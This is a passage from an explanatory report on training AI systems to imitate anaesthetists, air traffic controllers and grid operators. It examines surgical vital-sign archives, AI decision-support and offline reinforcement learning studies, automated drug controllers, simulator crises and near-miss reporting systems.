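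## What can be learned from anaesthetists' recorded work?

Anaesthetists produce complete records of their work far more often than grid operators restart a network. A large hospital handles tens of thousands of operations a year, and monitors and drug pumps record much of each one automatically. Most of the record covers maintenance, the period between the patient losing consciousness and the end of surgery. During maintenance, the anaesthetist repeats a short loop:

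1. Check the depth of anaesthesia. Sensors on the forehead pick up the brain's electrical activity, and a monitor converts it into the bispectral index, which runs from 0 (no detectable activity) to 100 (fully awake). The usual target is 40 to 60.
2. Check the heart rate and blood pressure, especially the mean arterial pressure, which is the average over a heartbeat.
3. Adjust the drugs. Propofol keeps the patient unconscious, an opioid such as remifentanil dulls the body's response to pain, and a vasopressor such as ephedrine raises blood pressure.
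4. Wait for the drugs to act, then check again.

Propofol also lowers blood pressure, so the same fall in pressure can require different treatments. If the index is 35, the patient probably needs less propofol. If it is 50, a vasopressor may be better, unless the surgeon has just cut a blood vessel and the patient needs fluid or blood.

### Two archives from one hospital

Two large open archives come from Seoul National University Hospital. *VitalDB, a high-fidelity multi-parameter vital signs database in surgical patients* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes 6,388 operations from 10 of the hospital's 31 operating rooms. The researchers' software took most readings every one to seven seconds, and those from the drug pumps every second. The researchers left in errors, such as gaps when a sensor came loose, because a working system would have to cope with them.

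The pump's program set some of the infusion rates in these records. In 55% of these operations, anaesthetists gave propofol by target-controlled infusion. The anaesthetist chooses a target concentration of the drug, and the pump calculates the infusion rate using a model of how the body distributes and clears it. The rate can therefore change while the anaesthetist does nothing, and an AI that learned to predict the rate would partly be copying the pump's program. VitalDB also stores the target concentrations, so engineers can train on those instead.

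Drugs given by hand are a bigger problem. For each operation, PhysioNet, which hosts medical datasets, lists only the total amounts of ephedrine, phenylephrine, fentanyl and extra propofol that staff injected. The hospital's usual dose of ephedrine is 5 mg, according to Lim and Lee (2026), so a total of 15 mg probably means three injections, but the total doesn't show when staff gave them. In the second-by-second record, the patient's blood pressure falls and then recovers for no visible reason. A model trained to imitate the anaesthetists could learn that low blood pressure corrects itself.

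Blood pressure readings can also be sparse. *Causal Effect and Personalization of Intraoperative Hypotension Burden* excluded 2,578 VitalDB operations because they lacked continuous readings from a line in an artery. Most patients without such a line would have had their pressure measured by a cuff every few minutes.

The second archive, INSPIRE, is much larger but less detailed. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe its 131,109 operations between 2011 and 2020 in *INSPIRE, a publicly available research dataset for perioperative medicine*. To protect patients' privacy, they kept only the median reading for each five minutes and rounded it to one of about twenty levels. *Higher intraoperative arterial-to-end-tidal carbon dioxide gradients are associated with postoperative respiratory morbidity* (2026) warns that two INSPIRE readings with the same time stamp may not be simultaneous. Staff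 also typed medications into the anaesthesia record as free text, and only half the operations have bispectral index readings.

INSPIRE's rounding also replaces the lowest 2.5% of readings of each kind with a single value, so a patient with worryingly low blood pressure can look the same as one close to cardiac arrest. This makes little difference to research on ordinary operations, but it removes much of what an AI imitating anaesthetists would need to learn about emergencies.

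Neither archive includes what the surgeon and anaesthetist said to each other or how the patient looked. An anaesthetist may raise the opioid dose because the surgeon has just announced the next incision, but in the record the dose rises before anything has happened to the patient.

### Comparing a machine with anaesthetists at six hospitals

*Clinical Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Decision Support System for General Anesthesia Management* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called ZW-AA-001 on the records of 1,008 operations at six Chinese hospitals. The system combines fixed rules, which respond when a reading leaves a set range, with neural networks, which adjust the propofol rate to the patient's age, weight and current condition. Its developers trained it by federated learning, in which each hospital trains on its own records and shares the resulting model settings rather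 than patient data.

The researchers replayed each operation and logged what the system would have recommended. They counted a match if the system and the anaesthetist acted on the same drug within a five-minute window, and calculated

agreement = (times both acted) / (times at least one of them acted)

This leaves out the long periods when neither did anything. Otherwise a system that never recommended anything would score well, just as a system imitating an air traffic controller would if it never spoke.

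| | Anaesthetists acted | System would have acted | Both | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol (change of dose) | 5,996 | 5,463 | 5,463 | 91.1% |
| Urapidil (lowers blood pressure) | 460 | 1,509 | 452 | 29.8% |
| Ephedrine (raises blood pressure) | 132 | 481 | 91 | 17.4% |
| Atropine (speeds up the heart) | 99 | 172 | 49 | 22.1% |
| Esmolol (slows the heart) | 7 | 5 | 5 | 71.4% |

Overall agreement was 73.3%, but it falls to 26.3% without propofol.

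The 91% only means that the system and the anaesthetist changed the propofol dose at about the same time. Some of these matches would happen by chance, because anaesthetists made about six changes per operation. Five-minute windows around six changes cover 30 minutes, and the median operation lasted 74 minutes. When both changed the dose, they moved it in the same direction only 68.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. In the other 1,717 cases, one raised the dose and the other lowered it. Chen and colleagues warn that following such advice blindly could make a patient's blood pressure collapse or leave the patient awake during surgery.

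It is also unclear how independent the test was. Chen and colleagues say they trained and validated the system on separate datasets, but they also describe a database of just over 1,000 patients as the foundation for both development and validation.

For blood pressure drugs, most of the disagreement comes from extra recommendations. The system matched 452 of the anaesthetists' 460 doses of urapidil, then recommended 1,057 more. The replay may have inflated the count of extra recommendations because nobody gave the patient the recommended drug, so the pressure could stay high and trigger the same recommendation again. Shadow trials in air traffic control have the same weakness.

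### Should the standard be the anaesthetist or the guideline?

Chen and colleagues suggest that the system may have had a lower agreement score because it followed guidelines more strictly than people did. They cite a recommendation to keep mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, and evidence that anaesthetists often let it fall lower before treating it. If that explains the disagreement, the system's score was lowered by correct decisions.

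The study's numbers give this explanation only limited support. About two thirds of the 1,570 extra doses were urapidil, which treats high blood pressure rather than low. The criteria called for urapidil when systolic pressure, the higher number in a blood pressure reading, passed 130 and diastolic pressure, the lower number, was at least 60. Such readings are normal for many older patients. The criteria called for ephedrine only when mean pressure fell below 60 or systolic pressure fell below 80, so the system could leave a mean pressure of 62 untreated, against the guideline.

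An anaesthetist who doesn't treat a high blood pressure reading may be busy, may know that this patient's pressure is always high, or may have heard that the painful part of the operation is nearly over. She may also have a bad habit. An agreement score penalises a machine that would have treated the reading, whatever her reason, and gives full marks to one that copies the bad habit. The score also needs a benchmark for how closely anaesthetists agree with each other, which this study lacks. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Real-World Applications of Personalized Anesthesia Using Policy Constraint Q Learning*, note that two experienced anaesthetists may differ by 1 mg of propofol per kilogram per hour on the same case. The average dose in their records was 3.9, so complete agreement with one anaesthetist would partly mean copying that person's preferences.

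Guidelines can't be the only standard either, because they are written for typical patients and the evidence behind them is incomplete. In *ETHER*, van Klei, Spies and colleagues (2026) describe a trial that assigned more than 3,200 patients to different strategies for managing low blood pressure during surgery, but still call for more work on the harms and benefits of treating it.

A reasonable compromise is to let guidelines set outer limits and use anaesthetists' choices as the standard within them. The imitator could cross those limits only if a clinician gave a reason. When the imitator and the anaesthetist disagree, other anaesthetists could judge the two options without knowing which was the imitator's. Chen and colleagues left out expert review because they worried about hindsight bias, but they recommend independent panels for future studies.

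### Improving on the records without straying far from them

Offline reinforcement learning is meant to improve on the anaesthetists in the records rather than copy their lapses. Its main danger is that it can overestimate how well untried doses would work, because the records contain no outcomes for them. Cai and colleagues developed Policy Constraint Q-Learning to keep a learned policy close to what anaesthetists did. They trained it on records of 1,293 brain operations, with readings every minute.

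The method has two restraints. The first adds a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = α × [log Σₐ exp Q(x, a) − average Q(x, recorded dose)]

Here Q(x, a) is the estimated future score for giving dose a in situation x, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term grows when any dose has a high estimate, and the second cancels this for doses that anaesthetists gave. Training therefore lowers the estimates for unfamiliar doses.

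The second restraint uses two more models. One predicts how the patient would respond to a proposed dose, and the other infers from that response the dose an anaesthetist would probably have given. In the simplest version, the penalty is the difference between the proposed and inferred doses. Cai and colleagues use a looser comparison so that the policy can still improve.

The policy's doses differed from the recorded ones by 7.9% on average, compared with 8.9% for the first restraint alone and 79% for a method with neither restraint. Its predicted score was 24% higher than the anaesthetists', but this prediction came from a model fitted to old records, not from using the policy on patients.

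The scoring rule is the weakest part of this work. It rewards the policy for keeping blood pressure near the patient's average over the whole operation, which nobody knows until the operation is over. The records also contain no bispectral index, so the policy has no direct measure of whether the patient is unconscious. The policy used 5% less propofol than the anaesthetists, which might be an improvement or might mean that some patients were too lightly anaesthetised.

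The researchers also wanted to discourage high doses when pressure was near the target. But the formula they give does the opposite:

dose penalty = (distance from target / target) × dose

The penalty is zero at the target pressure and grows as the pressure moves away from it. If a patient's pressure is rising because she is waking up, the policy loses more points for each unit of propofol it gives.

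Cai and colleagues did not compare their method with plain copying or with repeating the previous dose. Anaesthetists in the six-hospital study changed propofol about every 12 minutes. At that pace, a policy that repeated the last minute's rate would match the anaesthetist more than nine minutes out of ten, so being close to the recorded dose is weak evidence of skill.

A more recent study, *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), does compare its policy with plain copying, or behaviour cloning. It used 614 episodes in which burns patients aged 65 or over received propofol. The policy adjusts propofol and adds ketamine, a second anaesthetic. In a simulation learned from the records, it kept mean arterial pressure between 65 and 90 for 71.8% of the time, compared with 62.3% for behaviour cloning and 57.8%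 for a set of fixed rules. It never exceeded the dose limits, but only because a final step cuts any dose that would.

The system also withholds its recommendation when its confidence score is too low. It calculates this score from the uncertainty of its forecasts, the number of recent readings and the disagreement among its estimates of Q. When it withholds a recommendation, it shows the clinician which data are missing and leaves the decision to them. This happened in 7.3% of decision steps. Withholding a recommendation is useful only if the recommendation would have been bad, and Yuan and colleagues don't report whether that was so.

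The study also shows how learning from results can go wrong where copying might not. Only 38% of the recorded patients received ketamine, and the researchers warn that clinicians may have preferred it for patients with more stable circulation. If the records don't fully capture that stability, training can attribute its benefits to ketamine. The policy's average ketamine rate across all 614 episodes peaked at about 9 micrograms per kilogram per minute, close to the point at which the researchers' model predicts no further benefit. Behaviour cloning would at least have used ketamine about as often as the clinicians did.

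*Leveraging transformer-based artificial intelligence for enhanced anesthetic decision-making in orthopedic surgery* (Mao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to VitalDB. The system stays close to clinicians' recorded behaviour, excludes actions that break guidelines and abstains when its confidence is low.

### Controllers that need no demonstrations

Engineers have automated much of the maintenance loop without copying anyone. *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation* (2018) describes a clinician adjusting drugs as a feedback loop with irregular, intermittent corrections. A computer can make the corrections continuously. The earliest anaesthesia controllers used a standard formula from engineering:

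infusion rate = A × e + B × (sum of past e) + C × (how fast e is changing)

Here e is the measured bispectral index minus its target, and engineers choose the constants A, B and C. If the index is too high, the patient is too lightly anaesthetised, so the pump speeds up. The second term corrects an error that persists, and the third responds to a trend before the error becomes large.

Later controllers add a model that predicts the drug's concentration in the body. The model describes a typical patient, and feedback corrects for how the real patient differs. *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial of such a controller with 180 patients at three hospitals. The controller did better than anaesthetists who set the pump's targets themselves.

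McSleepy, a system from McGill University in Montreal, controls unconsciousness, pain relief and muscle relaxation together. *From Data to Decisions* (Kim, Lui and colleagues, 2025) reviews a pilot study in which it maintained anaesthesia without manual override in 16 of 20 heart surgery patients (80%). With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. Some of McSleepy's safety features come directly from clinical knowledge. Muscle relaxants stop a patient from breathing, so McSleepy waits after giving propofol before it gives the relaxant, as *Robotic Anesthesia* (2011) explains. If the anaesthetist has trouble ventilating the patient with a mask, she presses a button and the system withholds the relaxant.

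In a larger randomised trial, *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (2023), a controller kept all three components of anaesthesia at an adequate level 87% of the time, compared with 65% for anaesthetists. A system that copied those anaesthetists perfectly would also have managed 65%. Imitation is therefore probably the wrong method for keeping a measurable quantity near a known target, even though this task has the most demonstrations.

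But someone has to choose the controller's target, because the formula doesn't account for how low a blood pressure a particular patient can tolerate or whether the surgeon is about to make an incision. Anaesthetists' judgement is most valuable in choosing the target, and the archives record little of what they base that choice on.

### Which tasks have usable demonstrations?

There are many demonstrations of adjusting propofol during routine maintenance, and errors are usually easy to recover from. Propofol wears off within minutes, and too much shows up as a low bispectral index and usually as falling blood pressure, so a supervisor has time to step in. Too little is more dangerous to overlook, because a patient who has had a muscle relaxant can't move to show that she is awake. Van Klei and colleagues put spontaneously reported awareness at one or two cases in 10,000 procedures. An AI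 that imitates anaesthetists therefore needs a measure of anaesthetic depth as well as blood pressure. Errors with short-acting opioids such as remifentanil are also fairly easy to correct, but anaesthetists more often change the dose of these drugs in response to something the surgeon did.

Managing ordinary changes in blood pressure could become a good task for imitation. Anaesthetists do it in almost every operation, and the effect of a small dose of ephedrine soon passes. The obstacle is the record, because an AI can't learn when to give an injection without the time of each one. A hospital could fix much of this problem by having staff scan each syringe as they use it and note at the start what pressure they are aiming for and why.

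Emergencies are rare, so even good records contain few demonstrations of how to handle them. Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, happens in one or two of every 10,000 procedures and kills up to 5% of the patients who have it. At that rate, VitalDB would contain about one case and INSPIRE between 13 and 26, with the lowest blood pressures lost to rounding. The Multicentre Peri-operative Outcomes Group, a mainly American research network, has more than 28 million cases, which would include several thousand such reactions. But staff treating a collapsing patient have little time to type, so the recorded order and timing of drugs are likely to be least reliable in these emergencies. Simulated crises and incident reports may supply some of what is missing.

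Managing a difficult airway is probably the task least suited to learning from anaesthetists' records. VitalDB stores the anaesthetist's view of the larynx and the size of the breathing tube once per operation, but not how many attempts it took or how the anaesthetist moved the patient's head between them. An imitator's mistake would also be hard to correct, because a failed attempt can cause swelling that makes the next one harder, and the patient has only a few minutes of oxygen left.

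## Can simulators supply demonstrations of emergencies?

Cardiac arrest is another emergency that archives of routine work rarely contain. *Impact of Critical Event Checklists on Anaesthetist Performance* (Siddiqui, Ng and colleagues, 2019) cites a registry figure of 1.4 anaesthesia-related cardiac arrests per 10,000 children without heart disease. The rate for adults differs, but at this rate VitalDB's 6,388 operations would include about one arrest, with a 41% chance of none, and INSPIRE's 131,109 would include about 18. Recording a thousand arrests would take about 7 million operations. Those arrests would demonstrate several different skills, because an arrest caused by bleeding needs different treatment from one caused by a blocked airway.

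Instructors can stage the same emergency repeatedly in a simulator without hurting anyone. One American study recorded 284 simulated crises in 20 months. At the registry's rate, 284 cardiac arrests would occur in about 2 million operations. Whether such recordings are worth copying depends on what experts do in them and on whether the simulator responds as a real patient, airspace or power grid would.

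### What experts do in a staged crisis

*Simulation-Based Evaluation Among Board-Certified Anesthesiologists Managing Adverse Events* (Greenberg and Weinger, 2017) describes that study. It tested 263 certified anaesthetists at eight simulation centres, with a computer-controlled manikin as the patient and actors as the surgeon and nurses. The study used four crises: hidden bleeding, poisoning by a local anaesthetic, a dangerous heart rhythm followed by a heart attack, and malignant hyperthermia, in which anaesthetic drugs make the body overheat. An expert panel had agreed on 72 essential steps, 16 to 20 for each crisis, and trained raters checked the videos for these steps.

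The anaesthetists typically completed about four fifths of the steps. Raters judged roughly a quarter of the performances poor. Common failures were sticking with a treatment that wasn't working, not raising concerns with the surgeon, not calling for help and not following published guidelines. Some steps went wrong far more often than others:

| Crisis | Step | Sessions in which it happened |
|---|---|---|
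| Hidden bleeding | Ask for blood | 87% |
| Hidden bleeding | Ask the surgeon to open the abdomen | 73% |
| Hidden bleeding | Start giving blood | 42% |
| Malignant hyperthermia | Give the antidote, dantrolene | 77% |
| Local anaesthetic poisoning | Give the antidote, a fat emulsion | 94% |
| Local anaesthetic poisoning | Adjust the resuscitation drugs to suit the poisoning | 7% |

An imitator that made these choices as often as the anaesthetists did would withhold dantrolene from almost one patient in four. Engineers could instead make it always take the most common choice. It would then always give dantrolene, which is better than the average anaesthetist, but it would never adjust the resuscitation drugs or start giving blood, because most anaesthetists did neither.

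Few of the recordings are free of omissions. If an anaesthetist has a one-in-five chance of missing each of 18 steps, and the misses are independent, only about 2% of runs will be complete. Sriraman and colleagues showed that learning from records alone becomes very inefficient in this situation, when people slip more than once per run.

These results may make anaesthetists look worse than they are. Greenberg and Weinger note that the volunteers were away from their usual workplace and might not have reviewed these emergencies recently. But the volunteers were also younger than American anaesthetists in general, and more of them had specialist training, which probably raised the scores.

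Lack of practice is a likely reason for the omissions, since even an experienced anaesthetist can be new to a particular emergency. *Practice of debriefing of critical events* reports a survey of 186 Portuguese anaesthetists, including trainees. Only 8% had witnessed malignant hyperthermia, and 25% had seen a patient who needed a surgical airway, an opening cut in the front of the neck when no other route for oxygen works.

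### Choosing good runs instead of good people

It is difficult to identify the best anaesthetists and copy only them, as *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* (Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2021) shows. Eighteen participants in the American study took charge of a second crisis, and two raters scored each performance. The raters agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.57 for technical skill and 0.69 for teamwork and decision-making. But a person's score in one crisis barely predicted their score in the other, with correlations of about 0.2.

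The usual measure of reliability compares lasting differences between people with everything else that affects their scores:

reliability = P / (P + S/s + R/r + E/(s × r))

Here s is the number of scenarios and r is the number of raters. P is the variance in general ability, S is the variance from people doing better in some scenarios than others, R is the variance from raters' differing views of the same person, and E is the remaining variance. For the teamwork scores in one pair of crises, P was 1.10, S was 2.14, R was 0.42 and E was 0.81. Which crisis a person got therefore accounted for about twice as much variance as their general ability.

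With two scenarios and two raters, the formula gives a reliability of 0.43. Even an unlimited number of raters would raise it only to 0.51. Sinz and colleagues conclude that reaching 0.7, the minimum for most assessments, would take more than 20 scenarios with two raters. This estimate is rough because the study had only 18 participants. Based on the figures above, about ten scenarios would be enough to reach 0.7, but for the other pair of crises, 20 scenarios would give only 0.56.

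It makes more sense to score each recording and keep the good ones, whoever made them. A faultless response to hidden bleeding is a useful demonstration even if the same anaesthetist would mishandle a poisoning. But when more than one rater scored a session in the American study, they disagreed 28% of the time about whether the person in charge had met the standard for a certified anaesthetist. Borderline recordings therefore need several raters, or the engineer can leave them out.

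### Training the demonstrators first

People can also practise before anyone records them. Bielka, Kuchyn and colleagues (2024), in *Difficult airway simulation-based training for anaesthesiologists*, tested 24 anaesthetists in Kyiv with an average of about ten years' experience. In the harder of two scenarios, the manikin's swollen tongue blocked the breathing tube and a mask could not get air into its lungs. The guideline calls for a surgical airway at that point. The researchers ran the scenarios before training, the day after it and six months later, when 19 anaesthetists returned.

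| | Before training | Next day | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never started a surgical airway | 79% | 17% | 32% |
| Tried more than three times to insert the tube | 58% | 17% | 32% |
| Never called for help | 46% | 9% | 11% |

Before training, participants who started a surgical airway took more than seven minutes to begin. After training, participants who started one took about four minutes. An AI trained to imitate the first set of recordings, from before training, would usually have let the patient suffocate. The second set, from after training, is much better, and the third set suggests that people should record demonstrations soon after practising.

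However, the participants repeated the same scenarios, so they knew by the second round that the airway would be impossible, and some of the improvement may have come from remembering this. The repeated rounds can still show how to make a surgical airway, but they are much less reliable as demonstrations of when to stop trying to place the tube, because the anaesthetist may have decided before the scenario began.

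Demonstrators could also work from a checklist, but they may not use it. Siddiqui and colleagues introduced 25 senior trainees at a children's hospital in Toronto to a set of emergency checklists and then ran 78 simulated crises. Trainees used a checklist in only 14 (17.9%), and putting a printed copy in plain view made no significant difference. They used one in 45% of crises with a specific diagnosis, such as an allergic reaction, but in 2% of those that began with a general problem, such as low oxygen.

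Trainees who used a checklist scored 3.0 out of 6 on average, compared with 2.4 for those who didn't, on a scale where 4 is the level of a qualified specialist. This difference is weak evidence that the checklists improved performance, because the researchers randomly assigned access to the printed copy but the trainees chose whether to use a checklist. Those who had already worked out the diagnosis were probably more likely to use one. Organisers of a recording session can get people to use a checklist more easily by having an assistant read it aloud, since they want the best possible demonstration and not a test of the anaesthetist's memory.

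### Correcting what remains

Some omissions are too common to remove by discarding the sessions that contain them. Only 6 of 81 sessions on local anaesthetic poisoning showed the right adjustment to the resuscitation drugs, and those six may have had other faults. An instructor can enter the correct action in a recording at the point where it was omitted, but the rest of the recording still shows a patient who did not receive the treatment.

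A software simulator offers a better remedy. The instructor can return to the moment before the omission, enter the missing action and let someone continue from there. This produces a complete run in which the treatment takes effect. The procedure should be fairly easy with simulated aircraft or power lines, but with a manikin and actors, staff would have to restage much of the scene.

Engineers also need to know which of the demonstrator's actions were prompted. In the American study, actors gave scripted hints when a session stalled. If an anaesthetist had not given an electric shock for the dangerous heart rhythm within 12 minutes, the actor playing the surgeon suggested it. A shock at that point is too late, and a recording that omits the hint also makes it look like the anaesthetist's own idea.

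### Does the simulator respond as the world would?

A demonstrator reacts to what the simulator does, so any error in the simulator affects the recorded actions. In the Kyiv study, once the manikin had gone 20 seconds without oxygen, its blood oxygen reading fell by 3 percentage points every five seconds. A healthy adult who has breathed pure oxygen beforehand can usually go several minutes before the reading drops. An AI trained on these demonstrations could learn to give up on placing the breathing tube too early in such patients. It would also have no evidence about how children or very overweight patients differ, because the simulator's script is the same for every patient.

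Engineers can measure accuracy more easily for aircraft. Project Bluebird's digital twin of British airspace has to reproduce the exercises of the NATS training college, where its agents took their exam. Carvell and colleagues gave the twin the clearances, starting positions and wind from 46 trainee runs of three exam exercises, then compared its flight paths with those from the college's simulator. An aircraft passed if it stayed within 2.5 nautical miles and 5 flight levels (500 feet) of its counterpart. The college's instructors suggested these limits because smaller errors were unlikely to add or remove a conflict.

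All the aircraft passed in one exercise, 97.9% in another and 92.1% in the third. The researchers checked the rest by hand. The limits are half the separation minimum, so two aircraft each just within them, but in opposite directions, could be 5 miles closer together than they should be. Average errors were much smaller, at about a quarter of a mile and less than 40 feet.

This is good evidence that the twin can substitute for the college's simulator. The researchers compared one simulation with another, so the result isn't evidence about real flights. They also excluded aircraft that had received clearances the twin does not use.

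*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out what it would take to trust the twin more widely. The framework is an assurance case, a structured argument that ties each claim about a system to the evidence for it. It covers the incoming data, the twin's picture of the airspace, its predictions of flight paths and its connection to AI agents. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the twin meets the standard.

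One of their checks did compare simulated descents of the Boeing 737-800 with real ones that the model had not learned from. When both sets are ranked from quickest to slowest, descents of the same rank differ by about 32 seconds on average in the time they take to reach the bottom. That is close enough for many purposes, but the model learned from ordinary descents in the summer of 2019, and the framework deliberately excludes emergency aircraft from the real-flight data. If a cabin loses pressure, the pilots descend much faster than usual, and the twin has no recorded examples of how they do it. A controller who practised that emergency in the twin would be demonstrating how to handle an aircraft that might not behave like a real one.

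Under the framework, the twin would also warn an agent whenever a situation falls outside the range where the twin's predictions are reliable. The same warnings could label demonstrations, showing engineers which parts of a session to distrust.

Training simulators for power grids have a similar limit. Bose, Podmore and Spanel explain that most of them recalculate the grid every second and assume that all the generators in a connected area run at the same frequency. This looks realistic to operators because their screens update only every few seconds. But a simulator that assumes a single frequency can't reproduce swings like those before the Iberian blackout, in which generators in different regions speed up and slow down against each other. Newer simulators can calculate in steps of about 10 milliseconds, which would show the swings, but they need much more data about the equipment.

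### Thousands of hours that nobody has to keep

Grid operators already spend a lot of time in simulators. Bose and colleagues note that someone learning on the job might wait years to experience enough emergencies to become a good operator. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) therefore requires employers to give certain operators emergency training on a simulator or other technology that behaves like the grid. Its training standard PER-005, *Operations Personnel Training*, applies this rule to operators who control equipment whose overloading could endanger the wider grid, and to those with protection systems or guides for preventing such overloads. The US energy regulator, FERC, approved the standard in *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014).

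The standard doesn't set a number of hours, but according to Bose and colleagues, each operator's certificate requires 30 hours of simulation training, which can include discussions around a table. Since April 2021, a separate standard, NERC's *PER-006-1*, has required the staff who control power stations to learn how automatic protection systems work and how these can affect their plant.

European rules leave more to each company, and there is no Europe-wide certificate for control room staff. Bose and colleagues report that grid operators must train these staff for every state of the system, including blackout and restoration, and hold joint training with neighbouring operators. Most training takes place on the job, with simulators used wherever they would improve it.

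None of NERC's requirements in PER-005 would produce a demonstration. As evidence of training, a company must be able to show who attended, what the course was called and when it took place. It must keep these records for three years or for the time since its last audit, whichever is longer. It doesn't have to keep a record of the situations its operators faced or what they did.

Keeping recordings of trainees' responses should take little extra work, because the instructor's part of a training simulator already tracks their actions. PJM, a large American grid operator, has a classroom where 120 people can work on 30 simulations at once, so a single class could produce 30 recordings of the same emergency. An AI would learn general principles from these recordings more than particular actions, because the class operates an imaginary grid called Cascadia. Companies that train staff on a copy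 of their own control room could record responses that apply to their own lines and power stations.

The NATS college already keeps its trainees' logs, and its exercises can include events such as radio failure. But practising controllers and grid operators would make better demonstrators than trainees.

### Expecting trouble

People who enter a simulator know that something is about to go wrong. In the American study, every session contained a serious crisis, so treating each warning sign as real was always correct. In an operating theatre, it would usually be a mistake. The effect on an imitator follows from the rule for updating odds:

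odds after the sign = odds before × (how often emergencies produce the sign / how often ordinary cases do)

Suppose that every cardiac arrest begins with a certain fall in blood pressure, which also occurs in 1% of operations without an arrest. If half of all simulator sessions contain an arrest, a simulated patient whose blood pressure falls this way has a 99% chance of arrest. At a rate of 1.4 arrests per 10,000 real operations, a patient with the same sign has only about a 1.4% chance. An imitator that learned in the simulator to start emergency treatment at this sign would treat about 70 patients who didn't need it for every one who did.

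Emergencies are overrepresented in simulator recordings. Engineers can correct for this if they know how often emergencies really happen, or they can mix in a realistic number of routine records. Simulation centres could also run sessions in which the pressure falls and then recovers, to record people deciding to wait.

Recognising an emergency seems hard to demonstrate, even when people expect trouble. In *Clinical triggers and vital signs influencing crisis acknowledgment*, the time at which anaesthetists acknowledged a crisis varied by up to 421 seconds, or about seven minutes. Many did so only after the patient had deteriorated significantly. Such recordings would give an imitator inconsistent examples of when to begin treatment, even if everyone agreed on what the treatment should be. Simulator sessions are therefore better demonstrations of what to do after a diagnosis than of how to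 reach one.

### No real consequences

Because no patient can be harmed in a simulator, some people may try less hard, while others may act sooner than they would with a real patient. It is hard to tell which effect is stronger, although most of the anaesthetists in Kyiv never cut into the manikin's neck before training.

Acting without fear could improve a demonstration if fear delays people. But it would undermine methods that infer danger from how careful people are, like the one Hanslope and Aitchison tested in their cliff game. A grid operator who knows that a simulated blackout will end at lunchtime may skip a slow check that she would always make on shift, and an imitator would then learn to skip it too.

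### Only the emergencies that somebody imagined

A simulated emergency contains the signs that its designers thought of. A manikin can't feel hot to the touch, so in the malignant hyperthermia scenario an actor remarked that the patient felt warm. One advantage is that a microphone can capture the remark, while no monitor records the sensation. But a nurse in a real operating theatre may not mention the warmth, so the anaesthetist has to think of touching the patient. An imitator trained on the recordings could learn to rely on the remark and fail to check for warmth when nobody mentions it.

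Project Bluebird uses language models to generate more varied traffic. Keane and colleagues report that GPT-5, when told about its errors and allowed to try again, passed all their tests for scenarios in which no aircraft come into conflict. Those tests check whether a scenario has the requested number of aircraft, routes and crossing points. The team plans to add unexpected events such as storms, but a person or program will still have to come up with each one. A library of grid emergencies written before 2025 would probably have contained many overloads and few blackouts caused by excessive voltage, because Europe had never had such a blackout.

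Scenario designers also decide which treatments work. If the script makes the manikin recover as soon as someone gives the recommended drug, an imitator will learn that the drug always works, and a test on the same manikin will confirm it. Records of real emergencies are the best check on this, even when there are too few to learn from. Suppose reviewers checked an imitator's choices against the 18 or so arrests in an archive the size of INSPIRE and approved every choice. That would show, with 95% confidence, only that the imitator gets at least 85% of such cases right. But the evidence would come from real patients, and if the imitator failed all 18 cases, that would be enough to stop the project.

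## What can near-miss reports teach a machine?

An archive the size of INSPIRE would contain about 18 cardiac arrests. By March 2022, anaesthetists in Australia and New Zealand had reported 684 to a system called webAIRS. Such reports cover far more emergencies than operator logs do, and the emergencies are real, unlike those in a simulator. But people write the reports afterwards, choose which events to report and leave out most of what an imitator would need.

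### How the reporting systems work

*Adult perioperative cardiac arrest* (Bright, Endlich and colleagues, 2023) explains that any registered anaesthetist in the two countries can report to webAIRS. The form has optional fields about the patient and the operation, and space to describe what happened, what contributed to it and what helped. To protect patients' identities, the system stores age and the length of the operation only as ranges.

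Two anaesthetists' associations and a medical quality agency run a German system that accepts reports of critical incidents and near misses from anyone who works in health care. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) describes how trained staff edit each report before publication, removing blaming language, anything that could identify the people involved, and details that seem unimportant. Removing those details is risky for machine learning, because a detail that seems unimportant to an editor may be the cue the anaesthetist acted on.

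The largest aviation reporting system is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, tried to run its own programme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, a pilots' association, and the airline pilots' union said the reports could not go to the regulator. NASA took over in 1976 and had received more than two million reports from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others by the end of 2023, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. People have a strong incentive to report because the FAA generally will not fine or suspend them for an accidental violation they report within ten days, unless it involves a crime or an accident.

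Two NASA analysts screen each report, and an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify something. For reports that go into the public database, analysts add standard codes and remove identifying details. NASA then destroys the originals. The database gives the month and year of an event but not the day, as Newsday notes. In one record that the FAA reproduces, "ZZZ" replaces an airport's name and "Day 0" replaces the date.

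Grid companies in North America report disturbances through NERC's event analysis process. They send a short report after an event that meets set criteria, and a fuller analysis after a serious one. NERC publishes some of the lessons without naming the company. These reports can be closer to demonstrations than a pilot's account, because a company can reconstruct the sequence of events from its own measurements, as investigators did for the Iberian blackout. But the criteria mostly concern lost equipment, lost customers and failed control systems, so there may be no report when an operator almost opens the wrong breaker but notices in time.

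### Why a narrative is not a demonstration

A near-miss narrative describes only a few of the situations and actions that a demonstration would record, usually without times. In one German case, an anaesthetist took over a patient who had needed a massive blood transfusion, and replaced an empty infusion bag. The patient's heart rhythm became abnormal and systolic blood pressure rose to 250. The anaesthetist then discovered that two extension lines had filled with concentrated adrenaline, which the new infusion was washing into the patient. The report, as Schulz and colleagues quote it, includes one blood pressure reading but no times or doses, and does not describe how the anaesthetist brought the pressure down. A person can learn from it to check the lines after a handover, but a machine that imitates recorded actions and has to choose the next one would learn almost nothing about treating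 the patient.

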